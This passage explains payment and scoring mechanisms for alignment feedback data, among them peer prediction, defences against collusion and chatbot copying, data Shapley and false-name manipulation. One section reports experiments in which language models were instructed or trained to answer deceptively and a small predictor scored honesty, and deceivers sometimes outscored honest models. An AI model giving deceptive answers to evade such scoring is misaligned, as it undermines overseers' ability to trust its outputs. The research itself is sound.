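Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest writing is an approximate equilibrium if the language model's forecasts are close enough to the truth, which they admit is a strong assumption. Forecast errors matter more when each point pays more. Suppose a careful review takes extra effort worth $2 to the contributor and improves the prediction by 0.5 points on average. Each point must then pay at least $4 to make the effort worthwhile. At that rate, if the model's forecasts are off by 0.1 points, a contributor might gain up to 40 cents by exploiting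 the error. The theorem also doesn't exclude other equilibria. For example, contributors might all paste in the same stock phrase, which would be very easy to predict.

Lu and colleagues first had a chatbot rewrite every review as a list of judgments in a standard style, so that similar phrasing wouldn't earn points. They then used Llama 2, an open model, to compute the probabilities. Many commercial models don't provide these, so in an alternative version GPT-4 rated how strongly the contributor's review supported or contradicted each of the peer's judgments, from −3 to 3, and the score was the sum of these ratings.

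They tested the method on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, before chatbot-written reviews were common, and on about 198,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. Average scores dropped significantly when they replaced a review with one of a different paper or restaurant, or deleted every other sentence. Scores also dropped when they replaced the human conference reviews with ones by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The drop was larger for GPT-3.5, and it grew when the language model was given the abstract.

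These results are averages over many reviews, and an individual score may still be mostly noise. The chatbots are also several generations old, so the test provides little evidence about whether human reviews would outscore those of a current model. The method can also fail to reward the most valuable remarks in an alignment dataset. If only one contributor notices a serious flaw, her remark doesn't help predict anyone else's review, so she earns nothing for it. A popular misconception does help predict other reviews, so repeating it can earn a reward.

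### Evidence from AI models

The largest test of this idea used AI models instead of human contributors. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) had the models answer 37,079 questions from 85 fields. It scored each answer, without using the correct answers, by how much it helped another language model, the predictor, to forecast the other participants' answers.

One experiment used the scores for training. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs of answers from four copies of the same base model, one of which was instructed to deceive. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training worked less well when it used a 7-billion-parameter model's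 direct judgments of the answers.

Small predictors were often better than large ones at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. In one test, two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model answered the same questions, one honestly and one deceptively. The honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions when the predictor had half a billion parameters, but on only 44% when it had 3 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong predictor can infer much of the answer without help, while a weak one depends on the text it is given and loses more accuracy when that text is misleading. The pattern wasn't fully consistent, and they advise choosing a predictor by trying several on questions with known answers.

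The correlation between average scores and accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 across fields of mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge, where less accurate answers tended to score higher. Deceivers also scored better when there were more of them. When two or three of the four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter predictor gave them higher scores than the honest participants. A much smaller predictor did better, although its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

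The experiments show that this kind of score can identify honest reasoning in long texts without an answer key, at least in technical subjects. They don't show how people would respond to being paid by it. The models had no reason to save effort, and most of the deceptive ones lied because they were instructed to. Training pushed the 8-billion-parameter model towards high-scoring answers whether or not it understood the rule, whereas a human contributor would have to believe that careful feedback pays better than a quick paragraph. Results were weak in the humanities, so the score may also work less well for feedback on tone, politics or taste, where people have less common ground from which to predict each other.

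## Preventing payment for shortcuts, collusion and chatbot answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays nothing to people who always choose the first answer, but it pays people who follow a cue that varies from item to item, such as which answer is longer.

In the labelling example, suppose the longer answer comes first half the time. Two people who always pick the longer answer agree on every shared item and on half of all pairs of unrelated items, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per item, compared with 0.18 for a careful reader. At $1.11 a point, picking by length earns 56 cents per item for no effort, while careful reading only covers its cost.

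Paying more per point doesn't solve this. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, a share q of a contributor's potential peers pick the longer answer, and the rest read the answers. She scores 0.18 × (1 − q) on average if she reads and 0.5 × q if she picks the longer answer. Once q passes about 26%, picking the longer answer earns her more points, whatever a point is worth. Reading also takes effort, which lowers this threshold to about 13% if a point is worth $2.22.

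This can happen without contributors talking to each other. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that some users may rely on length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully.

### Why agreement rules can't exclude shortcuts

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) showed that this problem affects every mechanism that computes payments only from contributors' reports, works with any group of three or more, and needs no advance knowledge of how signals are distributed. Under each such mechanism, in some situations all contributors do better by reporting a signal that takes little effort to obtain than by reading.

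The proof starts with a cue on which people agree exactly as often, and in the same pattern, as careful readers agree about quality. Reports based on the cue look just like honest reports, so they earn the same. Following the cue saves the effort of reading, so everyone prefers it.

Honesty can still beat some cues under the theorem. If contributors agree only 60% of the time about which answer sounds more confident, picking that answer scores 0.10, and the developer can make reading the better choice for the group by paying at least $2.50 a point. Length is a more dangerous cue because contributors all agree on which answer is longer.

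Gao and colleagues then considered a developer who can sometimes consult a trusted evaluator, as a lecturer can when students grade each other's essays. The developer could keep peer prediction and add the evaluator's checks, or could instead pay according to the checks and give a flat amount for unchecked work.

Suppose an evaluator who is always right checks some of the items in the labelling example, and each checked label that matches the evaluator's earns $5. A labeller who reads the items matches 80% of the time, and one who judges by length matches 50%. The table shows how many items the developer must check.

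| Pay for unchecked items | What the checks achieve | Share of items checked |
|---|---|---|
| Flat amount | Reading is the best choice whatever others do | 13% |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule at $1.11 a point | Honest groups earn at least as much as groups that go by length | 30% |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule at $1.11 a point | Someone whose peers all go by length does better to read | 37% |

With flat pay, checks only have to make up for the effort of reading, while with peer prediction they also have to outweigh the money people earn by following the cue together. Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly natural conditions, making honesty the best-paid equilibrium takes at least as much checking with peer prediction as with flat pay. Their result covers every peer-prediction mechanism they knew of, including Correlated Agreement. Checks with flat pay also give a stronger guarantee, because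 honesty is then a best choice whatever the other contributors report.

### How well the assumptions fit alignment data

The comparison counts the number of checks and ignores the cost of the payments, which makes sense for grades or points but not for wages. In the example, a simple $5 bonus on checks pays careful readers an average of 53 cents per comparison, the same as the simple bonus for gold questions. Gao and colleagues' formula for scoring checks subtracts agreement across different items, which lowers the average to 20 cents, but a contributor can then lose $5 on a single item.

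There must also be a trusted evaluator, which rules out questions of personal taste. The evaluator must not follow the cue either, which is a reason to be careful about using a chatbot. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. Chatbots acting as judges preferred the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time, so contributors paid to match those judges would learn to choose the more flattering answer.

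The simplest version of Gao and colleagues' model assumes that the cue is unrelated to quality, but real cues are often related to it. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

If readers in the labelling example chose the formatted answer 65.5% of the time, someone who always picked it would score 0.155 against an honest peer, almost as much as the 0.18 she would score by reading. A point would then have to be worth about $8 to make reading worthwhile, even if everyone else were honest. Checks would also be less effective, because the formatted answer would be the better one about 76% of the time. At $5 per match, the developer would have to check nearly every item.

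It is hard to tell how far such figures reflect laziness. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers, which are naturally longer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest tendency for chosen answers to be longer. But training can enlarge even a modest tendency. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a chatbot trained with a reward model based on the paper's English comparisons came to give much longer answers, well beyond the lengths in the reward model's training data. The paper suggests that the comparisons may have favoured long answers.

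### Contributors who collude

Deliberate collusion is harder to prevent than a shared habit. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) studies payments for product reviews when some or all reviewers collude. One of its remedies uses at least four reviewers per item and pays a reviewer when exactly one of the others disagrees with their report, so unanimous groups earn almost nothing.

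In the labelling example, an honest reader finds that exactly two of the other three agree with her about 33% of the time, compared with 24% for a guesser. Paying a $2.31 bonus when this happens makes reading worthwhile and costs the developer 76 cents per label, the same as plain agreement pay. Four people who all pick the longer answer get nothing. But if they take turns picking the shorter one, the other three earn the bonus each time, and everyone averages $1.74 per item without reading.

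Jurca and Faltings show that dishonest equilibria always exist if contributors can agree on a plan before they see the items. The developer can still make honesty more attractive than these equilibria, as long as the colluders can't share their earnings. They also show that no payment based on reports can help if one person controls all the accounts.

Colluders who talk after examining the items are a bigger problem. Suppose a contributor knows that two of her three peers will report "harmful". Her payment then depends only on what she writes. If reporting "harmful" pays more, it does so whether or not she saw any harm, so no rule can make honesty strictly better in both cases. Peer prediction therefore works only if contributors don't know each other's reports.

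### When the shared cue is a chatbot

A chatbot is a more tempting cue than length because its answers are often good. Suppose a chatbot finds the better answer 80% of the time in the labelling example and makes its mistakes independently of human readers. Someone who copies it scores 0.18 against an honest reader, the same as she would by reading, with almost no effort. If her peer copies the same answer, she scores 0.5. *Artificial Effort* (2026) warns that the tasks economists use to measure how hard people work may now measure access to a capable AI model instead.

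Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to pay only for information that a chatbot couldn't have supplied. The developer has a chatbot label the items too, then sorts them by its label. It scores contributors with the Correlated Agreement mechanism, but subtracts agreement only across items with the same chatbot label. For two possible reports, the score is

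(1 if the two reports on a shared item match) − (1 if the reports on two different items with the same chatbot label match).

Among items on which the developer's chatbot prefers the first answer, two people who copied the chatbot will always have chosen the first answer. They therefore agree as often across items as on the same item, and score zero. Honest readers choose the first answer on 68% of these items. They agree 68% of the time on the same item and 56.5% of the time across items, so they score about 0.115. With this correction, a point must be worth $1.74 to make reading worthwhile, up from $1.11 without it.

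The cost rises as chatbots improve. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, honest readers score only 0.034 and a point must be worth $5.85, because human labels add little to what the developer already has. Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to tasks where human judgment is still the standard. They warn that it could reward the wrong patterns of agreement if chatbots become much better than people.

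The method also needs the developer's chatbot labels to resemble the ones that contributors copy. Suppose two contributors copy the same chatbot answers, but the developer's own run differs from theirs on a random tenth of the items. The copiers then score 0.18, more than the honest readers. Zhang and colleagues found that such mismatches are common in practice. Even with the same model, one run didn't fully account for the labels from another. After the correction, two people still usually had more in common than two chatbot runs did, or a chatbot and a person. The one exception was GPT-4 on preference comparisons.

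The researchers tested detection on two datasets. One had 3,459 social media comments, each labelled by five workers as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other had 10,461 preference comparisons, each labelled by two ordinary annotators and two experts. The researchers treated the original labels as honest and replaced some annotators with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied a chatbot, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the group.

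The table shows the chance that a genuine annotator outscored a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The cheats who copied chatbot answers used GPT-4.

| Labels | Correlated Agreement | With the chatbot correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The correction made a large difference only for preference comparisons, where it also did much better than ordinary Correlated Agreement on unfavourable mixtures of cheats. Ordinary Correlated Agreement scored 0.43 or lower in its worst tenth of trials, so in those trials it ranked cheats above honest annotators more often than not. The corrected score was 0.77 or lower in its worst tenth. But when the copiers used GPT-3.5, an older statistical method that estimates each annotator's error rates scored 0.96 on preference comparisons, compared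 with 0.91 for the corrected score.

A developer usually won't know which chatbot contributors used. Zhang and colleagues suggest computing a contributor's score separately for each likely model and keeping the lowest. An honest annotator should score reasonably well for every model, while a copier should score badly for the model they copied. In their test, copiers chose at random between two models, and the developer had labels from both. Someone who copied from a model missing from the developer's list could still go undetected. If every copier used a different model, the older methods would probably catch them as outliers, because their answers would have less in common.

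These results come from simulated cheats who didn't react to the score, and from models now several generations old. The theory also gives much weaker protection against people who read an item and then combine their own view with a chatbot's, for example by answering "yes" if either would. Some genuine annotators scored below the average cheat, so a low score justifies reviewing someone's work but not dismissing them. Other evidence of chatbot use is no more decisive. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that automated classifiers, behavioural clues and participants' own admissions gave different estimates of how common chatbot use was.

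### When contributors know more than they can report

Even without chatbots or collusion, honest contributors may drift from the developer's instructions. A person who reads an answer and must judge it "yes" or "no" usually forms a finer impression, such as slightly rude or very dangerous, and has to decide where "yes" begins. Peer prediction usually assumes that the person's signal is already yes or no.

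*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models each person's impression as a number, the sum of a quality that everyone perceives and private noise, both drawn from a standard bell curve. The developer asks people to answer "yes" whenever their number is above a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the developer pays for plain agreement. A contributor with an impression of 0.11 should say "yes", but she thinks there is only a 48% chance that her peer's impression is above 0.1, so she does better by saying "no". As people near the threshold do this, it might move to 0.13, then 0.16, and eventually everyone says "no" to everything. A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small error starts the same drift in either direction.

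Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents this collapse but moves the threshold towards the median, where half the items get each label. Suppose a developer wants contributors to flag only the most harmful tenth of answers, and everyone starts by doing so. A contributor who judges an answer to be exactly at that threshold expects a peer to flag it with probability 0.23, compared with 0.10 for answers overall, so she expects to earn more by flagging it. Her expected payment is highest if she flags everything in the top 37% of her own impressions. As others do the same, the threshold keeps moving until contributors flag the more harmful half of the dataset.

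Frongillo and colleagues found similar behaviour in two other well-known mechanisms. More thresholds can be stable if impressions fall into several distinct clusters, but a developer usually can't choose how impressions are distributed.

Their more robust mechanism collects finer reports than the developer needs. For instance, contributors might rate harm from 1 to 4, and the developer pays them using a version of Correlated Agreement that counts neighbouring ratings as a match. The developer then decides which ratings to convert to "yes". In the bell-curve example, the boundaries between ratings settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73, so the developer can flag roughly the worst 30%, 50% or 70% of answers.

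This gives the developer three options instead of one, but none of them picks out the worst tenth. A finer rating scale would give more options, but contributors would still settle on boundaries that the developer didn't choose. The results for finer scales come from numerical simulations that assume impressions follow a bell curve. A developer with a strict policy would do better to include borderline cases among its trusted checks, because a match then depends on the policy rather than on where other people draw the line.

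### Repairs and what they cost

Random pairing takes little effort and works well against small groups. If ten colluders work among 500 contributors, each has less than a 2% chance of being paired with another member. If they agreed to pick whichever answer starts with the earlier letter of the alphabet, they would average only 0.009 points per item. Someone who controls 150 of the 500 accounts would be past the 26% tipping point, so random pairing also needs identity checks. It also doesn't stop contributors from using answer length as a shortcut, because everyone can see it.

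Hiding assignments and other people's reports until everyone has submitted protects against colluders who compare notes, but it also means contributors can't pick their own items or ask a colleague about a hard one. Written questions to a supervisor are a reasonable substitute for asking colleagues, if everyone gets the answers.

A developer can correct for length or formatting in the same way as for chatbot labels, by subtracting agreement only across items on which the cue points to the same answer. In the formatting example, someone who always picks the formatted answer then scores zero, and a point has to be worth only about $1.52, down from $8, to make reading worthwhile. But each extra cue splits the data further. Five yes-or-no cues make 32 groups, so an annotator with 180 items has fewer than six per group on average. Contributors can also switch to a cue that the developer hasn't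 thought of, such as the first word of an answer, and Frongillo and colleagues think it seems impossible to rule this out completely.

The correction should affect only the payments and leave the original training labels unchanged, so that honest preferences for detail are kept. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which methods to remove length bias from reward models lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

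Trusted checks work even against cues that nobody has thought of, as long as the evaluators don't follow those cues too. When a cue often points to the right answer, gold questions help more than random spot checks because the developer can choose which questions to include. If the formatted answer is wrong on half of the gold questions, picking it earns no more than guessing, and careful reading regains its 30-point advantage.

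Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that gets more out of a small number of checks by arranging contributors in layers. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and each lower layer earns money by agreeing with the one above. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium. But contributors must know which layer they are in, and the top layer must work carefully under closer inspection than everyone else. A developer might also save expert time by checking suspicious reports more often than others, which Gao and colleagues leave to future research.

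## Paying by measured contribution with data Shapley, and how contributors game it

The developer may get more from experts' time by having them build a test set instead of checking contributors' labels. The experts decide the right answers to a set of comparisons that no contributor sees. The developer trains a reward model on the contributed data and pays each contributor according to how much her data improved the model's score on that test. Contributors then have no gold questions to spot. But their data overlaps, so the developer needs a rule for dividing credit for the improvement among them.

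### The Shapley value

The best-known rule comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for sharing the gains of any joint project. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount she adds to the gains when she joins, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

Suppose three careful readers from the labelling example judge the same comparison, and the developer takes a majority vote and breaks ties at random. The first reader to arrive raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 percentage points. The second adds nothing, because two readers are still right 80% of the time. The third raises accuracy to 89.6%, a gain of 9.6 points. Each reader is equally likely to arrive first, second or third, so each has a value equal to the average of the three gains, 13.2 points.

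If one of the three contributors guesses instead of reading, she adds nothing when she arrives first or last and lowers accuracy by 15 points when she arrives second. Her average, and so her value, is −5, and the two readers get 17.5 each. At about 1.5 cents a point, three careful readers would each earn the 20 cents that reading costs, but if one of them guessed, she would owe nearly 8 cents.

For n contributors, the value of contributor i is

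φ_i = (1/n) × Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where S runs over every group that doesn't include i, V(S) is the benefit from that group's data, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size. The formula averages what i adds to groups of each size, then averages over the sizes.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of the following fairness conditions, or axioms. A contributor whose data never changes the result gets nothing. Two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get the same. If the benefit is the sum of two scores, each person's value is the sum of her values for those scores. Everyone's values add up to the whole benefit. The simpler leave-one-out rule, which pays each contributor for what the model would lose without her data, breaks the last condition. It gives the three readers 9.6 points each, or 28.8 of the 39.6 they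 produced together.

### Estimating values without training a million models

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the rule to machine learning and called it data Shapley. V(S) is the test score of a model trained only on the data in S, and a contribution can be a single labelled item or everything one contributor sent. The exact calculation requires training a model on every possible group of contributions, or about a million training runs for 20 contributors.

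Their main shortcut is to sample random orders of contributors. For each order, the developer adds one contributor's data at a time, retrains after each addition and records the change in score. The developer repeats this with new orders until the averages settle. Once the score comes within the test's margin of error of the full model's score, the developer can stop that order and count the remaining contributors as adding nothing in it. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 items, small enough to calculate the true values exactly, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with those values.

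Even so, 200 sampled orders of 20 contributors take up to 4,000 training runs. That is practical for the small statistical models in most of Ghorbani and Zou's experiments, but not for a reward model with billions of parameters. Ghorbani and Zou also tested a faster version that passes through the data once in each order and checks the model's score after every item. Its values were close to the slower method's on synthetic data with a simple model, but the two sets of values had a correlation of only about 0.6 on two image datasets with some wrong labels.

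Data Shapley values are good at finding bad labels. Ghorbani and Zou flipped a fifth of the labels in a spam dataset and a tenth in two image datasets. Checking items from the lowest value up found the errors sooner than checking them in leave-one-out order, which was hardly better than checking at random for two of the three models. Partly because of results like this, data Shapley is becoming a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare, according to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024).

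Paying contributors by their Shapley values makes their pay depend on the developer's technical choices. When Ghorbani and Zou valued data from 22 British health centres using three types of model, any two types ranked the centres only somewhat alike, with average rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.52. A centre could go from well paid to badly paid because the developer switched to another type of model. The values also apply only to one fixed dataset. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls this a fundamental limitation, and notes that the calculation requires a lot of computation when data arrives regularly, as alignment data usually does.

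### Influence functions on preference data

A cheaper approach avoids retraining altogether. An influence function estimates how a trained model's test performance would change if one training item counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on reward models and preference comparisons. The influence of a comparison d is

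I(d) = −g_test · H⁻¹ g_d.

Here g_d is the gradient of the model's error on d, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would increase that error fastest. g_test is the same gradient for the test set, and the matrix H describes how the training error curves near the trained model's parameters. A positive result means that giving the comparison more weight would increase the model's error on the test set.

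For a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, H is far too large to invert, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. With 100,000 comparisons, the compression took about 11 hours and computing the influence scores took another minute and a half. Data Shapley would have required retraining the model thousands of times.

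To see whether the scores find biased labels, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. A flipped label had a worse influence score than an untouched one 80% of the time. For labels flipped to favour flattery, the figure was 71%. In the original dataset, without any flips, human checkers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

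That makes influence useful for deciding which labels to review, but setting pay by it would be harsh, since the checkers found that 38 of the 100 worst-scoring labels were correct and another 15 were ties. The scores also depend heavily on the test set. Fifty well-chosen comparisons were enough to detect the bias, but the 80% figure dropped to 62% with a test set from a different source.

An influence score differs from a Shapley value because it considers only a small change to the complete dataset. Like leave-one-out, it therefore gives little credit for good data that other contributors have also supplied. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proposes using influence scores, or retraining without some of the data, in place of exact Shapley values. In its auction, data providers state what it costs them to share their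 data, and the developer buys the cheapest data relative to its quality and estimated contribution. The payment rule gives providers a reason to state their costs honestly, which is separate from whether their data is honest.

### Why valuable data need not be honest

Data Shapley rewards data that raises the test score, but honest data can lower it. In Ghorbani and Zou's study of health centres, Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, although nobody had accused the centre of sending bad records. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but Nottingham's diagnosed and healthy patients didn't differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that differences like this made the centre's data look harmful. In another dataset on hospital readmissions, records from racial minorities received lower values.

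Changing the test set can reverse such results. Ghorbani and Zou also calculated the value of photographs from a collection that was 21% female and 5% black, using a test set with equal numbers for each combination of sex and skin colour. The most valuable fifth of the photographs all showed women, and every photograph with a negative value showed a man. The developer therefore decides whose data is valuable when it chooses the test set.

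If the developer's staff label the preference data used as the test set, contributors earn more by adopting the staff's views. Min and colleagues simulated something close to this. They used influence scores to adjust a simulated labeller's priorities towards those of a simulated expert, and agreement between the two sets of labels rose by 15.8%. This helps only if the labeller's job is to apply the expert's standards.

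Contributors can also exploit a test without sharing the preferences it rewards. One of Min and colleagues' test sets contained only comparisons in which the better answer was also short. Anyone who learned this could probably score well by always picking the shorter answer, without reading either one. Keeping the test secret helps, but contributors can still learn about it from their payments. They can send one batch that favours short answers and another that favours long ones, then see which earns more.

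Redundant work earns little even when careful and honest. In the labelling example, a single reader has a value of 30 points, but with three readers, each has a value of only 13.2. If the developer buys two more labels for the same comparison, the value per reader falls to 8.8 points. At the same rate per point, each reader's pay drops from 20 cents to about 13, although reading still costs them 20. A developer that wants several opinions on each item has to raise the rate or guarantee a minimum payment.

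Ghorbani and Zou say they don't propose paying people exactly by value, and they consider data Shapley more useful for understanding the data. A developer could instead use low Shapley values to choose work for expert review, and base pay on what the review finds.

### Copying data under a second name

Contributors can raise their total payment by submitting under several identities, which is called false-name manipulation. Suppose Ana and Ben hold the same data, which is worth 6 to the developer, and a second copy adds nothing. Whoever arrives first adds 6, and each arrives first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 3. If Ana opens another account and submits her data again, the developer sees three identical contributions worth 2 each, so Ana collects 4 and Ben gets 2.

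More copies would bring Ana closer to 6. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proved that when data has diminishing returns and copies add no benefit, each copy raises the copier's total Shapley payment or leaves it unchanged, and the total approaches what her data would be worth if nobody else had contributed. The first copy brings the largest gain. If Ben copies his data too, both are back to 3, and the developer has four accounts to value instead of two.

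Copying data can raise a contributor's payment because the Shapley value gives equal total weight to groups of every size, and copying shifts that weight towards small groups, where the copier's data still adds a lot. In an example from Han and colleagues, a contributor adds 3 when she arrives first, 2 on average when she arrives second and 1 when she arrives third. If she submits one copy of her data, the weights on these amounts change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so her total payment rises from 2 to 7/3.

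The Banzhaf value, a related measure of voting power, averages what a contributor adds to each possible group, weighting all groups equally. Most groups are middle-sized, so very small ones count for less than they do in the Shapley value. Han and colleagues proved that under the same conditions, a first copy leaves the copier's total Banzhaf payment unchanged and further copies reduce it. They also designed a "Robust Shapley value", which reduces the weight on small groups until copying can't increase the copier's total payment. The table applies these rules to Ana and Ben.

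| Rule | No copies (Ana, Ben) | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4.50, 1.50 |
| Banzhaf | 3, 3 | 3, 1.50 | 2.25, 0.75 |
| Robust Shapley | 3, 3 | 2, 1 | 1.50, 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ana can profit from copying only under the Shapley value. But under the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values, her copy still lowers the payment to Ben, an honest contributor, so she might copy her data just to drive him away.

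These two rules also leave part of the 6 unpaid, which a developer that has promised to share out a fixed budget can't do. If it scales the payments up to total 6, Ana gets 4 and Ben gets 2 again. Changing the weights can't prevent this, because the three accounts hold identical data. Any rule that pays the same for identical data and pays out the full amount will give Ana's two accounts two-thirds of it.

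Changing a few words in each copy doesn't help Ana much under the robust rules. Han and colleagues showed that if each altered copy adds at most ε beyond the others, and is otherwise as useful as an exact copy, the changes raise the payment by at most ε per account.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019), an earlier proposal, makes copying expensive instead by requiring everyone who sells data to buy a model too. Each participant submits a prediction task along with its data, and pays for the improvement it gets over a model trained on its own data alone. The market divides these fees by Shapley value, using a measure of benefit that includes what each participant gains as a buyer. A contributor who copies data must enter each copy as a separate participant with its own task, and so must pay for each copy as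 well.

Suppose two companies' models each score 30% on a shared task when trained alone and 80% when the companies pool their data. At $1 per percentage point, each company pays $50 for the improvement and receives $50 for its data. If one company enters the same data under two accounts, it pays $100 and receives about $67, so it loses about $33.

Ohrimenko and colleagues proved that copying doesn't pay in this market when copies leave the model unchanged and each participant's data is more useful the more data others bring. The proof doesn't strictly require the second condition, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. They tested the market on handwritten digits, with one honest participant and one who added up to four copies of its data. The copier's total share grew with each copy under plain Shapley values based on accuracy, but the two participants kept equal shares under the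 new measure. The scheme could suit companies that all want the resulting model, but paid labellers have no improvement to pay for because they aren't buying a model.

### Splitting data between names

A contributor can also gain by splitting data between accounts, without copying anything. Suppose Ana's and Ben's data are worth 1 together and nothing apart. Each contribution then has a Shapley value of 1/2. If Ana divides her data between two accounts, and the model needs both parts as well as Ben's data, each of the three contributions is worth 1/3. Ana now gets 2/3 for the same data.

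In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) use this example to prove that no payment rule can both give every reported account its exact Shapley value and be false-name-proof. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can raise her total payment by replacing one honest account with several. Exact Shapley values require paying each account 1/2 before the split and 1/3 after it, so Ana raises her total from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting.

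The gain can be much larger in a bigger group. If n contributors are all essential and one splits her data across k accounts, her payment is nk/(n + k − 1) times what she would earn with one account. With ten contributors and three accounts, she earns 2.5 times as much. Datasets rarely depend on each other this strongly, but Burnat and Davidson point out that one provider may well own two rare categories of data, or two halves of a translation, that are useful only together.

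Making accounts costly limits the damage. With two essential contributors, Ana's second account earns her an extra 1/6 of the total, and a third only another 1/12. If each additional account costs her a tenth of the total, in identity checks or rent to the account's registered owner, she will stop at two. Unscaled Banzhaf values also remove the incentive to split in this example, because Ana still receives 1/2 with two accounts and only 3/8 with three. Ben again loses money when she splits.

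Another remedy is to calculate Shapley values for individual data items and pay each group the sum of the values of its items. Burnat and Davidson describe this rule, the Faithful Group Shapley Value, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025 to counter "shell companies", the false identities a provider creates to inflate its payment. If Ana has two items and Ben has one, and all three are essential, Ana gets 2/3 of the total payment whether she uses one name or two. But a provider can still increase its payment by copying items, because each copy counts as a new item.

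### Grouping similar data before valuing it

Burnat and Davidson's own fix, the quotient semivalue, groups similar data and values the groups instead of the accounts. ("Semivalue" is the general term for measures like the Shapley and Banzhaf values.) The developer first looks for evidence that two items are really the same, such as matching text, a common source or high similarity in a language model's internal representation. It links such items, and everything joined by a chain of links becomes one group. It then replaces each group with a standard version, for example by deleting duplicates, so that ten copies don't count ten times in training. It calculates a Shapley or Banzhaf value for each group and divides that value among the accounts that contributed to the group.

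According to the paper's second theorem, a contributor gains nothing by using false names if the manipulation leaves the groups and their standard versions unchanged, and if the division within each group gives her accounts the same total share as her single account would have had.

That second condition is difficult to meet when honest people hold the same data. In the copying example, all three accounts fall into one group worth 6. If the accounts share it equally, Ana's two get 4 in total, the same as without the repair. The developer could credit each item to whoever submitted it first, which would remove the gain from copying but leave either Ana or Ben with nothing. To avoid that, the developer would have to know that two of the accounts belong to Ana. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that it's impossible to tell one person with two accounts from two people with identical data by looking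 at the submissions alone.

They tested the method on an artificial classification task with eight data providers, one of whom cheated. The table shows the cheater's total pay as a multiple of what she would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs. The Banzhaf figures are unscaled.

| What the cheat did | Shapley by account | Banzhaf by account | Shapley by group, using similarity | Shapley by group, with owners known |
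|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied data to a second account | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Copied it with small changes | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Split data cleanly between three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Spoiled some of her own labels | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Grouping by similarity removed the gain from copying but not the gain from clean splits, where a contributor sends different items from each account. Because no two of those items look alike, the developer needs evidence about the accounts themselves, such as shared payment details or verified identities. None of these measures makes contributors honest about content. In the last row, a contributor with spoiled labels still earned more than half of what she earned with honest ones under the Shapley value, and grouping made no difference.

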